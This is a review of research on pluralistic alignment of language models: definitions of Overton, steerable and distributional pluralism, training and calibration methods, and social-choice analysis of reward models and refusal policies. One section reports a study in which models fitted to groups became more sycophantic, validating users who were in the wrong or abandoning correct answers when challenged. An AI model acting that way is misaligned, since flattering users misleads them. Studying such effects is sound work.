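A group may rate a model lower because its members hold different values, use the model for different tasks, or get worse answers in their own language. Researchers can rule out different tasks by giving every group the same prompts and answers. Zhang and colleagues did this in a separate survey of 15,000 people, representative of the same five countries. They showed each participant 20 everyday prompts with answers chosen to express different values, professionally translated where necessary. Preferences varied widely within every country, so differences in tasks can't account for all the disagreement in ratings. But most of the variation was between people in the same country, and a national average would miss it.

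A group may rate a model lower because it answers less well in their language or because its answers reflect different values. These causes are hard to separate because a person's language and values often go together. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla et al., 2026) cites evidence that models built for particular regions can be fluent in the local language and still reflect American values. But differences in values can't explain why a model makes more arithmetic errors in Swahili than in English. One test would be to have bilingual people judge a model's answers to the same question in English and in their other language. If they preferred the English answer because it was clearer and more accurate, the problem would be quality, whereas if they found both answers clear and accurate but suited to the wrong country, the problem would be values.

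Agarwal and colleagues argue that PRISM and Community Alignment mostly record which generic answers people like, not the values behind those choices. To build their own dataset, PLURAL, they used language models to turn the value-survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 invented dilemmas, each with a reply the person would be expected to prefer and one they would not. The dataset is entirely in English to exclude differences in language. In tests, people in India, Brazil and Japan were asked which of two replies was more typical of their country's values, and they favoured models trained on PLURAL. That question is more directly about values than "which is better?", but the replies in the training data reflect a language model's guesses about what a person with certain survey answers would want. A classifier could identify a respondent's country 89% of the time from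 the original survey answers and 78% of the time from PLURAL, so the conversion loses some information.

Language probably doesn't explain HUMAINE's age gap, since young and old people within each country presumably used English. Differences in tasks are a more likely explanation because participants chose their own topics. The published data include information about each conversation's task, so researchers could compare old and young people who asked for the same kind of help. If older people still ranked Magistral lower for personal advice, for example, the topic would be a less likely cause. They might disagree with its advice or find its style tiresome, and researchers couldn't tell which from their votes alone.

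## Three pluralistic goals and the methods for reaching them

If old and young people want different advice, a developer can include both kinds in one reply, let users choose a perspective, or vary the answer from one conversation to the next. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) turned these options into three precisely defined goals, which later reviews of the field have kept.

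### Definitions

Let x be a question, such as whether adult children should take in a parent who can no longer live alone.

- A model is Overton pluralistic if its reply to x includes every reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues call the set of reasonable answers the Overton window, after a term in political science for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- A model is steerably pluralistic if its reply faithfully reflects an attribute that someone specifies. The attribute can be a group, a value or a school of thought.
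- A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population G if it is as likely to give each answer to x as members of G are.

An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers can add their own restrictions, for example to exclude unsafe answers.

Suppose again that 70% of people in Country B answer yes to the question and 30% no. Model X sets out the case for both sides in every reply, even when a user asks for only one. Model Y argues for whichever side the prompt names, and answers no if the prompt names neither. Model Z ignores any instruction to take a side and answers yes 70% of the time and no 30%.

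| | Overton | Steerable | Distributional, for Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | Yes | No | No |
| Model Y | No | Yes | No |
| Model Z | No | No | Yes |

Model X doesn't match Country B's distribution because it never picks a single answer, whereas each survey respondent does. Model Y's default answers are 0.70 away from Country B's. Model Z matches Country B exactly, but each user gets only one side, which may not be the side they asked about.

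A more flexible model could reach all three goals by responding differently to different requests. But Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the Overton and distributional goals can conflict for a single prompt. A typical respondent wouldn't give a reply that contains every answer.

### What each goal asks of a model's abilities

Steerable pluralism, like steered fit, depends mostly on skill. But the definition doesn't cover what the model does when nobody steers it. Model Y would be just as steerable if its default answer were yes, so a developer can reach this goal without deciding on a default alignment. The same is true of personalisation, which Ziems and colleagues, in their review of human-centred models, count as steerable pluralism with one user's values as the attribute.

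Sorensen and colleagues warn that a model trained too heavily towards one perspective may lose the ability to take up others. Developers may still want some limits on steering, since few would let users steer a model towards hate speech.

Distributional pluralism requires a specified population. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a general assistant like ChatGPT should match, but they don't have an answer. For many open-ended questions, nobody has data on how people would respond. The goal is better suited to uses that need many answers, such as piloting a questionnaire or simulating a society, than to giving advice. A model that met it would also express harmful opinions as often as people in the population hold them.

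A model can also be close to the population overall and still omit an answer. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model splits 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that 10% of the group chose.

Overton pluralism requires knowledge of the views people hold, which probably improves with capability, and a judgment about which of those views are reasonable. Suppose again that most people in a country believe antibiotics cure colds. The Overton window excludes this belief because it is meant for questions without an established correct answer. But whether to bar a religious minority from teaching has no verifiable answer, and 70% of that country's adults support the ban, so it belongs in the window if public support is the criterion. The developer can keep it out only by adding a restriction,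 and would still have to make that decision for a more capable model.

A badly chosen window can also create false balance by making a fringe view look as well supported as the mainstream one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that 2024 models struggled to do this.

To score an Overton reply, Wu and Bodhwani compare the views it contains with a set of views that people actually support:

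coverage = supported views in the reply / all supported views

validity = supported views in the reply / all views in the reply

If people support five views and a reply lists eight, including four of those five, its coverage is 0.8 (four of five) and its validity is 0.5 (four of eight). Researchers need both numbers because a model can raise its coverage just by listing more views.

Overton pluralism can also avoid the lower bound on default error, because two groups that disagree may both accept a reply that presents both sides.

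### Narrowing by post-training

Sorensen and colleagues also proposed that ordinary post-training makes models less distributionally pluralistic, because it doesn't reward them for keeping the proportions of views that a base model learns from its training text.

They tested base and post-trained versions of several models on GlobalOpinionQA, taking the average over five prompts. These are the Jensen-Shannon distances from Americans' answers, where lower is closer:

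| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Base models were also closer to Japanese and German answers in every comparison. On a 120-question personality inventory, the only exception was GPT-3, and Sorensen and colleagues couldn't confirm that the two GPT-3 versions they tested were a base model and its descendant.

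These models are old and small, but newer work has produced similar results. Jang and colleagues saw the error grow during OLMo-2's training, and GPT-6 Sol gave nearly uniform answers when it played 256 different Americans.

The distances don't show that base models hold more accurate information about populations. Against a group that splits 70 to 30, a model that splits its answers evenly has a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.17, while one that always gives the majority's answer has a distance of 0.41. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models often spread their answers evenly whatever the question. Some of their advantage therefore probably comes from this even spread, although post-training does reduce the variety of answers.

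Post-training may be less harmful to the other two goals. Ziems and colleagues report an argument that post-training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long conversational replies usually include a few perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues think this depends on what raters reward, and raters also tend to like assertive answers. Post-training should help with steering, because it teaches models to follow instructions.

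Sorensen and colleagues suggested pursuing distributional pluralism by training on more text from the target population and on survey data. They weren't sure that training on surveys would carry over to new questions. Several of the methods below test whether it does.

### Methods for covering a range of views

In Modular Pluralism, which Feng and others proposed in 2024, developers train several small models, each on text from a different community. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a response, and a main model combines the responses into one reply.

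This makes it easy to see where a view came from. But as Wu and Bodhwani point out, the main model can't restore the views of a community that has no model. If the system combines probabilities rather than text, the result also depends on how developers divide up the communities. Suppose one community model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and two others give it 0.2. With equal weights, the average is 0.43. If the developer splits the first community into two whose models both give 0.9, the average rises to 0.55 without any change in people's views.

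Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single model to cover several views without being asked. Their method has four steps:

1. They started from ValuePrism, a dataset of 218,000 social situations with lists of relevant perspectives, removed near-duplicates, and made sure each situation had at least five perspectives.
2. They trained a small model to judge whether two sentences express the same perspective. A matching rule then pairs each perspective in a reply with at most one on the list, so a reply can't get credit twice for the same point.
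3. They taught the main model a fixed format, a list of perspectives followed by a summary, using 16,000 examples written by a larger model.
4. They applied reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes several replies, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely.

A reply can earn up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for format. Without the points for avoiding repetition, replies kept getting longer during training, and the model raised its coverage by padding them. When the researchers gave repetition as much weight as coverage, average coverage for situations with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

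These results are from the researchers' own test, which uses the same kind of data as the training, and from an adjusted version of OP-Bench, an outside benchmark. Higher scores are better on both, but the scales differ.

| Model | Own test | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
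| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

On their own test, a model with 3 billion parameters beat GPT-5.4 by a wide margin, but on OP-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored highest and the 3-billion model scored below Modular Pluralism. Some of the improvement must therefore come from learning what ValuePrism's lists look like. But the 8-billion model improved a lot on both tests, and it now gives several views by default. Training can evidently change this behaviour without making the model larger.

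A language model wrote the target perspectives in ValuePrism and people reviewed them afterwards, so a view it didn't generate can't earn any reward. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may favour the values of majority groups. Their score also has no equivalent of validity, so the model being scored isn't penalized for a perspective that nobody holds, as long as it differs from the rest of the list.

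### Training on demographic profiles

Nationality is a crude attribute to steer a model by, because people within a country disagree so much. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) replaced it with profiles of 11 traits, including country, age, income, occupation, education and religion. They used answers to 16 World Values Survey questions from ten countries. They dropped any combination of profile and question for which people with the same profile gave different answers, which left 56,152 examples.

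They then trained models from the Qwen3 family by reinforcement learning. The model reads a profile and a question, reasons about how the person's traits might bear on the question, weighs the options, and chooses one. It gets a reward for matching the survey answer exactly and a small reward for format, but no partial credit for near misses. A variant that gave partial credit was less accurate on a 4-billion-parameter model (46.3% against 47.9%).

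On profiles not seen in training, the 8-billion-parameter version was right 48.6% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o (48.5%) and ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 (45.1%). It also improved by 5.3 percentage points on eight countries absent from its training data. Zhu and colleagues report that its general performance on five standard benchmarks stayed roughly the same, which is useful evidence that steered fit can improve separately from general capability.

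The consensus behind the training data is weaker than it appears. About 33% of the samples share a profile with another sample. In the other two thirds, only one person has the profile, so disagreement is impossible. DVMap mostly learns to predict individuals from their traits, and its training data leaves out cases where people with the same profile disagree. Keeping those cases and using the majority's answer lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 47.9% to 46.5%. Zhu and colleagues treat them as noise, but under distributional pluralism a model should reproduce that disagreement.

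The method is also least accurate on the most contested topics, where it would be most useful. Accuracy on a topic had a correlation of -0.86 with how evenly people's answers were spread.

Other researchers describe a person at greater length. Wu and Bodhwani mention MPTA, which uses survey records to build personas that can be much more informative than "a Catholic woman of 60." However, Wu and Bodhwani warn that generating many different personas doesn't show how common each kind of person is, which a distributional claim requires.

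### Supervised calibration of distributions

A model's estimate of a population's opinions may be roughly right but too confident. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, correct for this without retraining the model. They prompt it for a group's opinion distribution and fit a regression that predicts each option's real share from the share the model gave it. They then apply the regression to the model's estimates for new questions and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

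Calibration improved the fit in 94.8% of settings across 15 models, three surveys and several ways of extracting a distribution. The average improvement over all settings was 16.3%. As few as one to ten examples could be enough. Naming the group in the prompt didn't improve the fit consistently. Calibration also made the fit worse for some groups while improving it for others.

The effect on differences between models is more relevant to the question of capability. These are average scores when the prompt named a group and the model stated percentages, using the Wasserstein distance:

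| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 85.5 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.9 | 86.6 |
| Mistral Large | 82.6 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 78.7 | 86.1 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 74.8 | 85.3 |

Calibration narrowed the range from 10.7 points to 2.2, and OLMo-2, by far the smallest of the open models, almost caught up. Much of the apparent advantage of larger models on these surveys may therefore have come from stating more sensible percentages, which a simple correction can approximate.

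But the regression uses only the model's numbers, not the meaning of the options. If a model gives two options 20% each, the regression gives both the same corrected share, even if half of the group chose one and a tenth chose the other. Calibration can therefore correct a model's overconfidence without adding information about which answer a group prefers. A regression that ignored the model and gave every option an average share would also make all the models score alike. The narrower range is therefore not evidence that OLMo-2 has as much information about these groups as Claude does.

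### Subgroups in Singapore

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested steering within Singapore, a small, diverse country. They used 214 World Values Survey questions that 2,012 Singaporeans had answered, and defined 98 subgroups by sex, age, ethnicity, religion, or a pair of these. They told each model to answer as a typical Singaporean from a subgroup and checked whether it gave the subgroup's most common answer.

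GPT-4.1, which is now several generations old, was right 57.4% of the time. Even a perfect model would probably fall short of 100%. On a ten-point scale, only a fifth of the group may have chosen the most common answer, and in a subgroup of 36 people, that answer may have won by one or two votes.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven small open models on single traits and some pairs of traits, such as sex and religion. They tested the models on unseen pairs, such as age and ethnicity, and average accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Sailor2-8B, a model built for South-East Asia, improved from 35.6%, the lowest of the seven, to 72.0%, the highest. For these subgroups, fine-tuning on a small amount of relevant data helped more than GPT-4.1's greater general capability.

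The improvement barely carried over to free-form answers, so learning to pick the right number on a scale seems to be a fairly narrow skill. A judge model preferred the fine-tuned models' expression of the subgroup's values to GPT-4.1's only 2.2 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning, and several of the changes were not statistically significant.

Before fine-tuning, the models better represented Singaporeans who were Chinese, young, male or Christian. Their average accuracy was 48.5% for Chinese people aged 25 to 34 and 38.1% for Malays aged 35 to 44. Fine-tuning improved accuracy for every listed combination of age, ethnicity and religion, but it didn't favour subgroups with lower initial accuracy. Among 13 combinations of age and ethnicity, Malays aged 55 to 64 started with the second-lowest accuracy and gained the least.

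Tan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning narrowed the gap between subgroups in accuracy but widened it in average error, which takes into account how far off each answer is. They measure the gap relative to the worst subgroup's error. Across combinations of age and ethnicity, the largest average error fell from 0.313 to 0.215 and the smallest from 0.232 to 0.145. The gap therefore widened only in relative terms, from 26% to 33% of the largest error. In absolute terms it shrank from 0.081 to 0.070, and the worst-served subgroup was better off than before.

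### Side effects of fitting a group

A model that learns to say what a group likes to hear might also learn to flatter. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, looked for this in four open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They fitted each one to 13 groups of Americans, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status, in three ways:

- naming the group in the prompt
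- fine-tuning on replies that argue for the group's most common answer
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer those replies to replies that argue for other answers.

This produced 156 versions. The researchers tested each one on survey questions held out of training and on seven measures of sycophancy. Three measures rate replies to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The other four use factual questions and record whether the model changes its answer when the user suggests a wrong one or says "I don't think that's right".

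DPO matched the groups' answers best. On questions where groups disagreed, models trained with it picked their own group's most common answer 40.6% of the time and another group's 28.0% of the time. Before training, both figures were 29.1%. Naming the group in the prompt produced a gap of only about 2 points between the two figures. DPO improved the match for every group, but women gained about three times as much as men and overtook them. Democrats, who were already better represented than Republicans, widened their lead.

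Fitting a model to a group could make it more sycophantic on one measure and less on another. Fitting to Republicans made the model less validating towards the people who wrote the Reddit posts in all four base models, and fitting to Democrats made it more validating in three of the four. But the models fitted to Democrats also gave up fewer correct answers when challenged. Because such changes partly cancel out, an auditor who averaged the seven measures could miss them. By one reasonable threshold, the average would show no change in 9 of the 52 DPO models, although in each of them at least one measure moved by more than a standard deviation.

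The study can't show whether a model fitted to Democrats defers more to Democrats, because the researchers removed clues to the user's identity from the sycophancy tests. They measured how the training changed the model's treatment of users in general. Also, not every change in validation is a change in deference. The Democratic and Republican training data contain the same questions with opposite preferred answers, and some of those questions resemble the Reddit posts. A model that has learned one side's view of family obligations may simply judge a post about them differently. Zhao and colleagues accept this interpretation, and note that they trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

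### Which combinations researchers have tested

Wu and Bodhwani sorted the literature up to October 2026 by goal and by whose opinions serve as the standard. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 stated both clearly enough to include. Some works count more than once, which gives 38 entries:

| Goal | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
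| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The study by Fu and colleagues is one of four in the Overton row. DVMap is one of nine on steering towards subgroups, and the calibration study is one of five on subgroup distributions. Modular Pluralism appears under both steering towards subgroups and country distributions.

The zero for steering towards a whole population partly reflects Wu and Bodhwani's rules, because work that steers a model towards a general perspective often doesn't specify a population. The zeros for Overton pluralism matter more. No eligible study had examined which views the members of a particular country or subgroup consider reasonable and then checked whether a model covers them. Opinions about what is reasonable probably differ between groups too. For example, many people in Country A may think it reasonable to move a father into a care home, while most people in Country B may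 not consider it an option.

Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark to fill this gap. Researchers would put the same question to well-sampled groups, collect possible answers from them, and record which answers each group considers relevant or defensible. A model would get credit for attributing a stereotypical view to a group only if people in the group had endorsed it. Researchers would also have to look for views that models rarely produce, since respondents can't endorse an answer that nobody shows them.

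### Representing opinions and deciding what to do

A critic can accept all three goals and still object that they only represent opinions. An assistant that knows 70% of a country would bar a minority from teaching still doesn't know how it should respond to the head teacher who wants a discriminatory advertisement. Schuster and Kilov complain that current training methods don't give a model's moral answers enough justification or legitimacy, and their complaint seems to apply here too.

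Sorensen and colleagues want developers to state whom or what a model is meant to be aligned with, clearly enough for others to test it. They don't aim to settle what that target should be. They also regard pluralism as valuable in itself, partly because exposure to different ideas improves deliberation. Wu and Bodhwani likewise separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. A polling tool should reproduce the real distribution of beliefs, while a tool for public debate might give more space to neglected arguments.

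This is a good reply for polling and simulation, where the whole task is to describe opinions. It is less complete for an assistant, because each goal implies some answer to who decides. With an Overton reply, the woman with the job offer decides for herself, but only after the developer has chosen which views are reasonable enough to show her. With steering, whoever writes the prompt chooses the perspective, and that may be a company rather than the user. With distributional pluralism, the advice she gets depends on chance.

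Leaving the decision to the user is appealing when the choice is hers, as it is here, but some systems have to act. A content filter must either remove a post or leave it up, so it can't just list the reasonable views about the post.

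## Choosing one answer for groups that disagree

When a content filter removes a post, it removes it for everyone, including people who wanted to read it. An assistant's policy on which requests to refuse also has to apply to everyone, because if the developer refused a request from one group and accepted it from another, anyone could get help by claiming to belong to the second group. So the developer needs a rule for combining what different people want into a single policy.

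Suppose parents often ask an assistant how to read a teenager's private messages, and the developer is considering three policies. Under X, the assistant refuses. Under Y, it suggests kinds of monitoring that the teenager knows about. Z is the same as Y but with a longer warning. Here is how much two invented groups value each policy, with three summary figures:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
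| Value to 60% of people | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Value to the other 40% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average value | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Value to the worse-off group | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Majority voting and maximising average value both select X. Maximising the value to the worse-off group selects Y. Training a reward model on everyone's comparisons also favours Y, but for a less obvious reason.

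### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns when its training data leave out something that affects raters' choices, such as which group each rater belongs to. They proved that the model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning a comparison with another answer.

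The proof uses the Bradley-Terry formula, in which raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every other answer. The scores fit the data best when, for each answer,

average predicted win rate = average actual win rate

because otherwise a small change in that answer's score would improve the fit. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so they must also have higher actual ones. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

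In the example, 60% of people prefer X to each alternative, so X wins 60% of its comparisons. Y wins 40% of its comparisons with X and 100% of those with Z, because both groups prefer Y to Z, so its average is 70%. The best-fitting scores are about -0.31 for X, 0 for Y and -1.55 for Z. A reward model with these scores predicts that 42% of raters prefer X to Y, but 60% actually do.

If the developer drops Z from the comparisons, X wins 60% and Y wins 40%, so the Borda count selects X. The model's capability does not affect these results. The same assistant could follow X or Y equally well, and making it more capable would not show which rule to use.

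Z has this effect because it is nearly a copy of Y. Voting theorists call such options clones. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that language models routinely produce clones, since the same substantive answer can be phrased in many ways. The answer that training rewards most may therefore depend on how many versions of each answer the developer happened to sample.

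Y's victory also requires raters who nearly always choose the policy they value more, as Siththaranjan and colleagues assume. Suppose instead that a rater who values x at u(x) and y at u(y) prefers x with probability

1 / (1 + e^-β(u(x) - u(y)))

where a higher β means more consistent choices. Y then has the highest Borda count only if β is above about 9.7, at which point raters choose the better of two policies about 87% of the time when the values differ by 0.2. If β is 5, X wins 63% of its comparisons and Y only 53%. Inconsistency helps because people are least consistent when they care least, so a pair of policies that splits the vote more evenly may differ little in value.

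According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours answers that are broadly acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. Critics say this rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can also fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head. X is such an option here.

Developers can change the rule unintentionally. Some replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, to remove what they regard as noise. Halpern and colleagues show that this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, the policy would change from Y to X.

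### Average value and distortion

The Borda count can also favour a majority at a minority's expense. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Maximising average value would keep the information in, because most users gain only a little from seeing it less, while poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

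But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that even infinitely many comparisons don't generally contain enough information to find the answer with the highest average value. They warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average value this lack of information can cost. They define a training method's distortion as

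best achievable average value / average value the method achieves

in the worst case over all populations, with values between 0 and 1 and unlimited data. In the three-policy example, choosing Y instead of X gives a ratio of 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8.

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^-β) / (1 - e^-β)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. To see why, suppose a fifth of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining four fifths value that answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With β at 5, every comparison splits almost exactly 50 to 50, because a few people with a strong preference balance many with a weak one. Yet the first answer has an average value of 0.20 and the others 0.08. A developer who sees only the votes can't tell which answer is the valuable one.

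Standard reward-model training can do worse than this limit. If the assistant can move any distance from the earlier model, the distortion is at least about twice the limit when β is large, and never more than the square of the limit. If the assistant has to stay close to that model, as is usual, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback has the lowest possible distortion in both cases. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat on average. Although this method has the best guarantee for average value, in the three-policy example it selects X, which 40% of people value at 0.1.

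The same mathematics applies to leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes. Gölz and colleagues show that the top-ranked model may give users much less value on average than a lower-ranked one.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended the guarantee to every group at once, including overlapping groups. In a test with ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. However, their method relies on giving different answers to people in different groups. If the developer could apply X to the first group and Y to the second, the average value would be 0.84 instead of 0.64. The 0.20 difference comes from having a single refusal policy, and a better training method can't remove it.

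### Maximising the worst-off group's value

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model can't represent groups with different preferences. For a group with a sufficiently distinctive set of preferences, the distance between the pooled reward model's parameters and the group's own is at least

ε(1 - η) / 4D

where η is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how far its preferences stand out from those of other groups, and D limits the size of the numbers that describe each answer. The bound is therefore highest for small, unusual groups.

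They tested this by having GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different tastes. These are the accuracies of a single reward model at predicting each group's choices:

| Ratio of majority to minority raters | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

With ten majority raters for every minority rater, the reward model was right less than half the time for the minority, which is worse than a coin toss.

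The proposed remedy has two stages. The first sorts raters into groups by assigning each one to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, refitting the models, and repeating. The second trains the assistant, at each step improving its score for the group where that score is currently lowest. Against the original model, an assistant trained this way won 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. An assistant trained on a single reward model with the 10 to 1 ratio won 55% and 45%, respectively.

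These results don't show what happens when the groups want incompatible things. In another experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. But none of the three policies on teenagers' messages satisfies both groups. The raters were also simulated, and GPT-4 judged the comparisons.

Finding the worst-off group is also a problem because a group's comparisons show only differences in value. Adding 0.4 to all of the second group's values, making them 0.5, 1.0 and 0.9, would leave its votes unchanged. The worse-off group would then get 0.5 from X and 0.2 from Y, so the rule would select X instead of Y. A developer therefore has to decide what counts as being equally well off, because the votes don't determine this.

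The rule can also favour a lottery. If the assistant followed X for a random 31% of requests and Y for the rest, both groups would get an average value of about 0.45. But a parent who was refused could ask again, so in practice the policy would be close to Y.

### Choosing the voting rule openly

Since training on comparisons already applies a voting rule, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose one deliberately. They suggest several places to put it:

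- A jury ranks the answers to each prompt, and an explicit rule merges the rankings before the reward model learns from them.
- A model learns to predict ratings from people's characteristics. The developer then simulates the ratings of a representative sample and combines them.
- The system simulates a vote on each new prompt and returns the winning answer, or a list of several winners.

The second and third proposals need accurate predictions of what different people would say. A more capable model may predict better, although it could still caricature some groups. Better predictions would make the simulated votes more accurate but wouldn't determine how to count them.

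No way of counting has every property people might want. Conitzer and colleagues cite Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a collective one. Arrow proved that a rule must be a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, if it has two properties: it always ranks A above B when everyone does, and its ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two. The Borda count is not a dictatorship, but it lacks the second property, so removing Z can change its choice between X and Y.

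People may also misreport their preferences. In the three-policy example, the majority could get X back by claiming to prefer Z to Y. Y would then win only 40% of its comparisons, while Z would win 50% and X would still win 60%. Some rules make misreporting harder. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 while two others give it 6. By reporting 0, she can pull the average down from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. A drawback of the median is that it ignores how far her score is from the others.

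### Public input

Anthropic's researchers themselves wrote the original constitution for its models, in a way they called fairly ad hoc. Conitzer and colleagues mention Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI and work by OpenAI as company efforts at a more principled approach.

For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an assistant. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. It reported that this model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a model trained on its own principles, and performed about equally well in language and mathematics. Changing who chose the principles therefore changed the model's behaviour with little apparent effect on its capability. However, a bias test does not measure how well the model fits the views of those 1,000 people.

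Even with public input, somebody has to set a rule for how much support a principle needs and what to do when a majority in one group accepts it and a majority in another rejects it. Halpern and colleagues add that someone must use discretion when the principles in a constitution conflict.

### Group composition and technical choices

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, by Ali and others, used ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to test how much these choices matter. Each person rated five replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, such as toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same reply disagreed roughly 85% of the time.

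The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on different versions of this feedback. Training on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on ratings from White rather than Black participants raised it by 0.046. For toxicity, they could compare group composition with technical choices:

| Comparison | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
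| Women's ratings or men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale or two-point scale | 0.044 |
| All ratings or the majority's rating | 0.084 |
| DPO or another training method (GRPO) | 0.139 |
| All ratings or only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

In each row, the first option produced the less toxic model. How the researchers combined the ratings therefore mattered more than whether the ratings came from women or men, perhaps partly because people within each group also disagreed a good deal.

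The largest difference is partly due to the amount of data, since only about 15% of the replies had unanimous ratings. The amount of data is less likely to explain why majority voting did poorly. Averaging the ratings also leaves one label per reply, but it reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating (0.242), while majority voting reduced it by 0.158. Averaging preserves some information about how strongly the minority disagreed, which majority voting discards.

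Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer. Their study used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the models' replies and counted a lower score as an improvement. But men and women had disagreed about how toxic the original replies were, so a method that does well by one judge's standard may still be unfair to people with a different standard.

### Costs of each rule and the case for accepted procedures

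For the policy on teenagers' messages, the rules impose these costs:

| Rule | Choice | Who loses | What the rule overlooks or requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | X | The 40% group, which gets 0.1 instead of 0.6 | Overlooks how much the minority cares |
| Highest average value | X | The same group | Requires values that votes don't reveal |
| Borda count | Y | The 60% group, which gets 0.2 instead of 1.0 | Depends on which other answers people compare |
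| Worst-off group first | Y | The same group | Requires a common standard of being well off |

Different numbers could change who loses. In the Pell Grant example, maximising average value protects the minority that majority voting harms. A developer who chose a rule after seeing the results could therefore justify almost any policy, and the people who lost would have little reason to accept it.

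This is one argument for prioritizing an agreed procedure over any fixed formula. Conitzer and colleagues expect broader participation to make a system fairer, bring in facts the developer missed, and increase public acceptance. Gabriel sees the main challenge as finding fair principles for people who disagree, not discovering the correct moral theory. A parent who wanted Y may accept X more readily if she had a say in how the developer would decide, can see the reasons, and can ask for a review of the policy.

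Procedures also have drawbacks. They take time, and a vote on how to vote needs its own rule. They can leave out people with a great deal at stake. The raters in this example might all be parents, even though the messages belong to teenagers. Fair procedures can also reproduce bad values, as Kazeev and Phan warn, so some rights may need protection from any vote.

A developer also can't consult the public about every request an assistant might receive. It could use a public procedure to decide whose views count, which rights no vote can override and which voting rule to use, and then apply that rule automatically. Some groups would still lose, but the developer would have had to defend the rule before knowing which ones.
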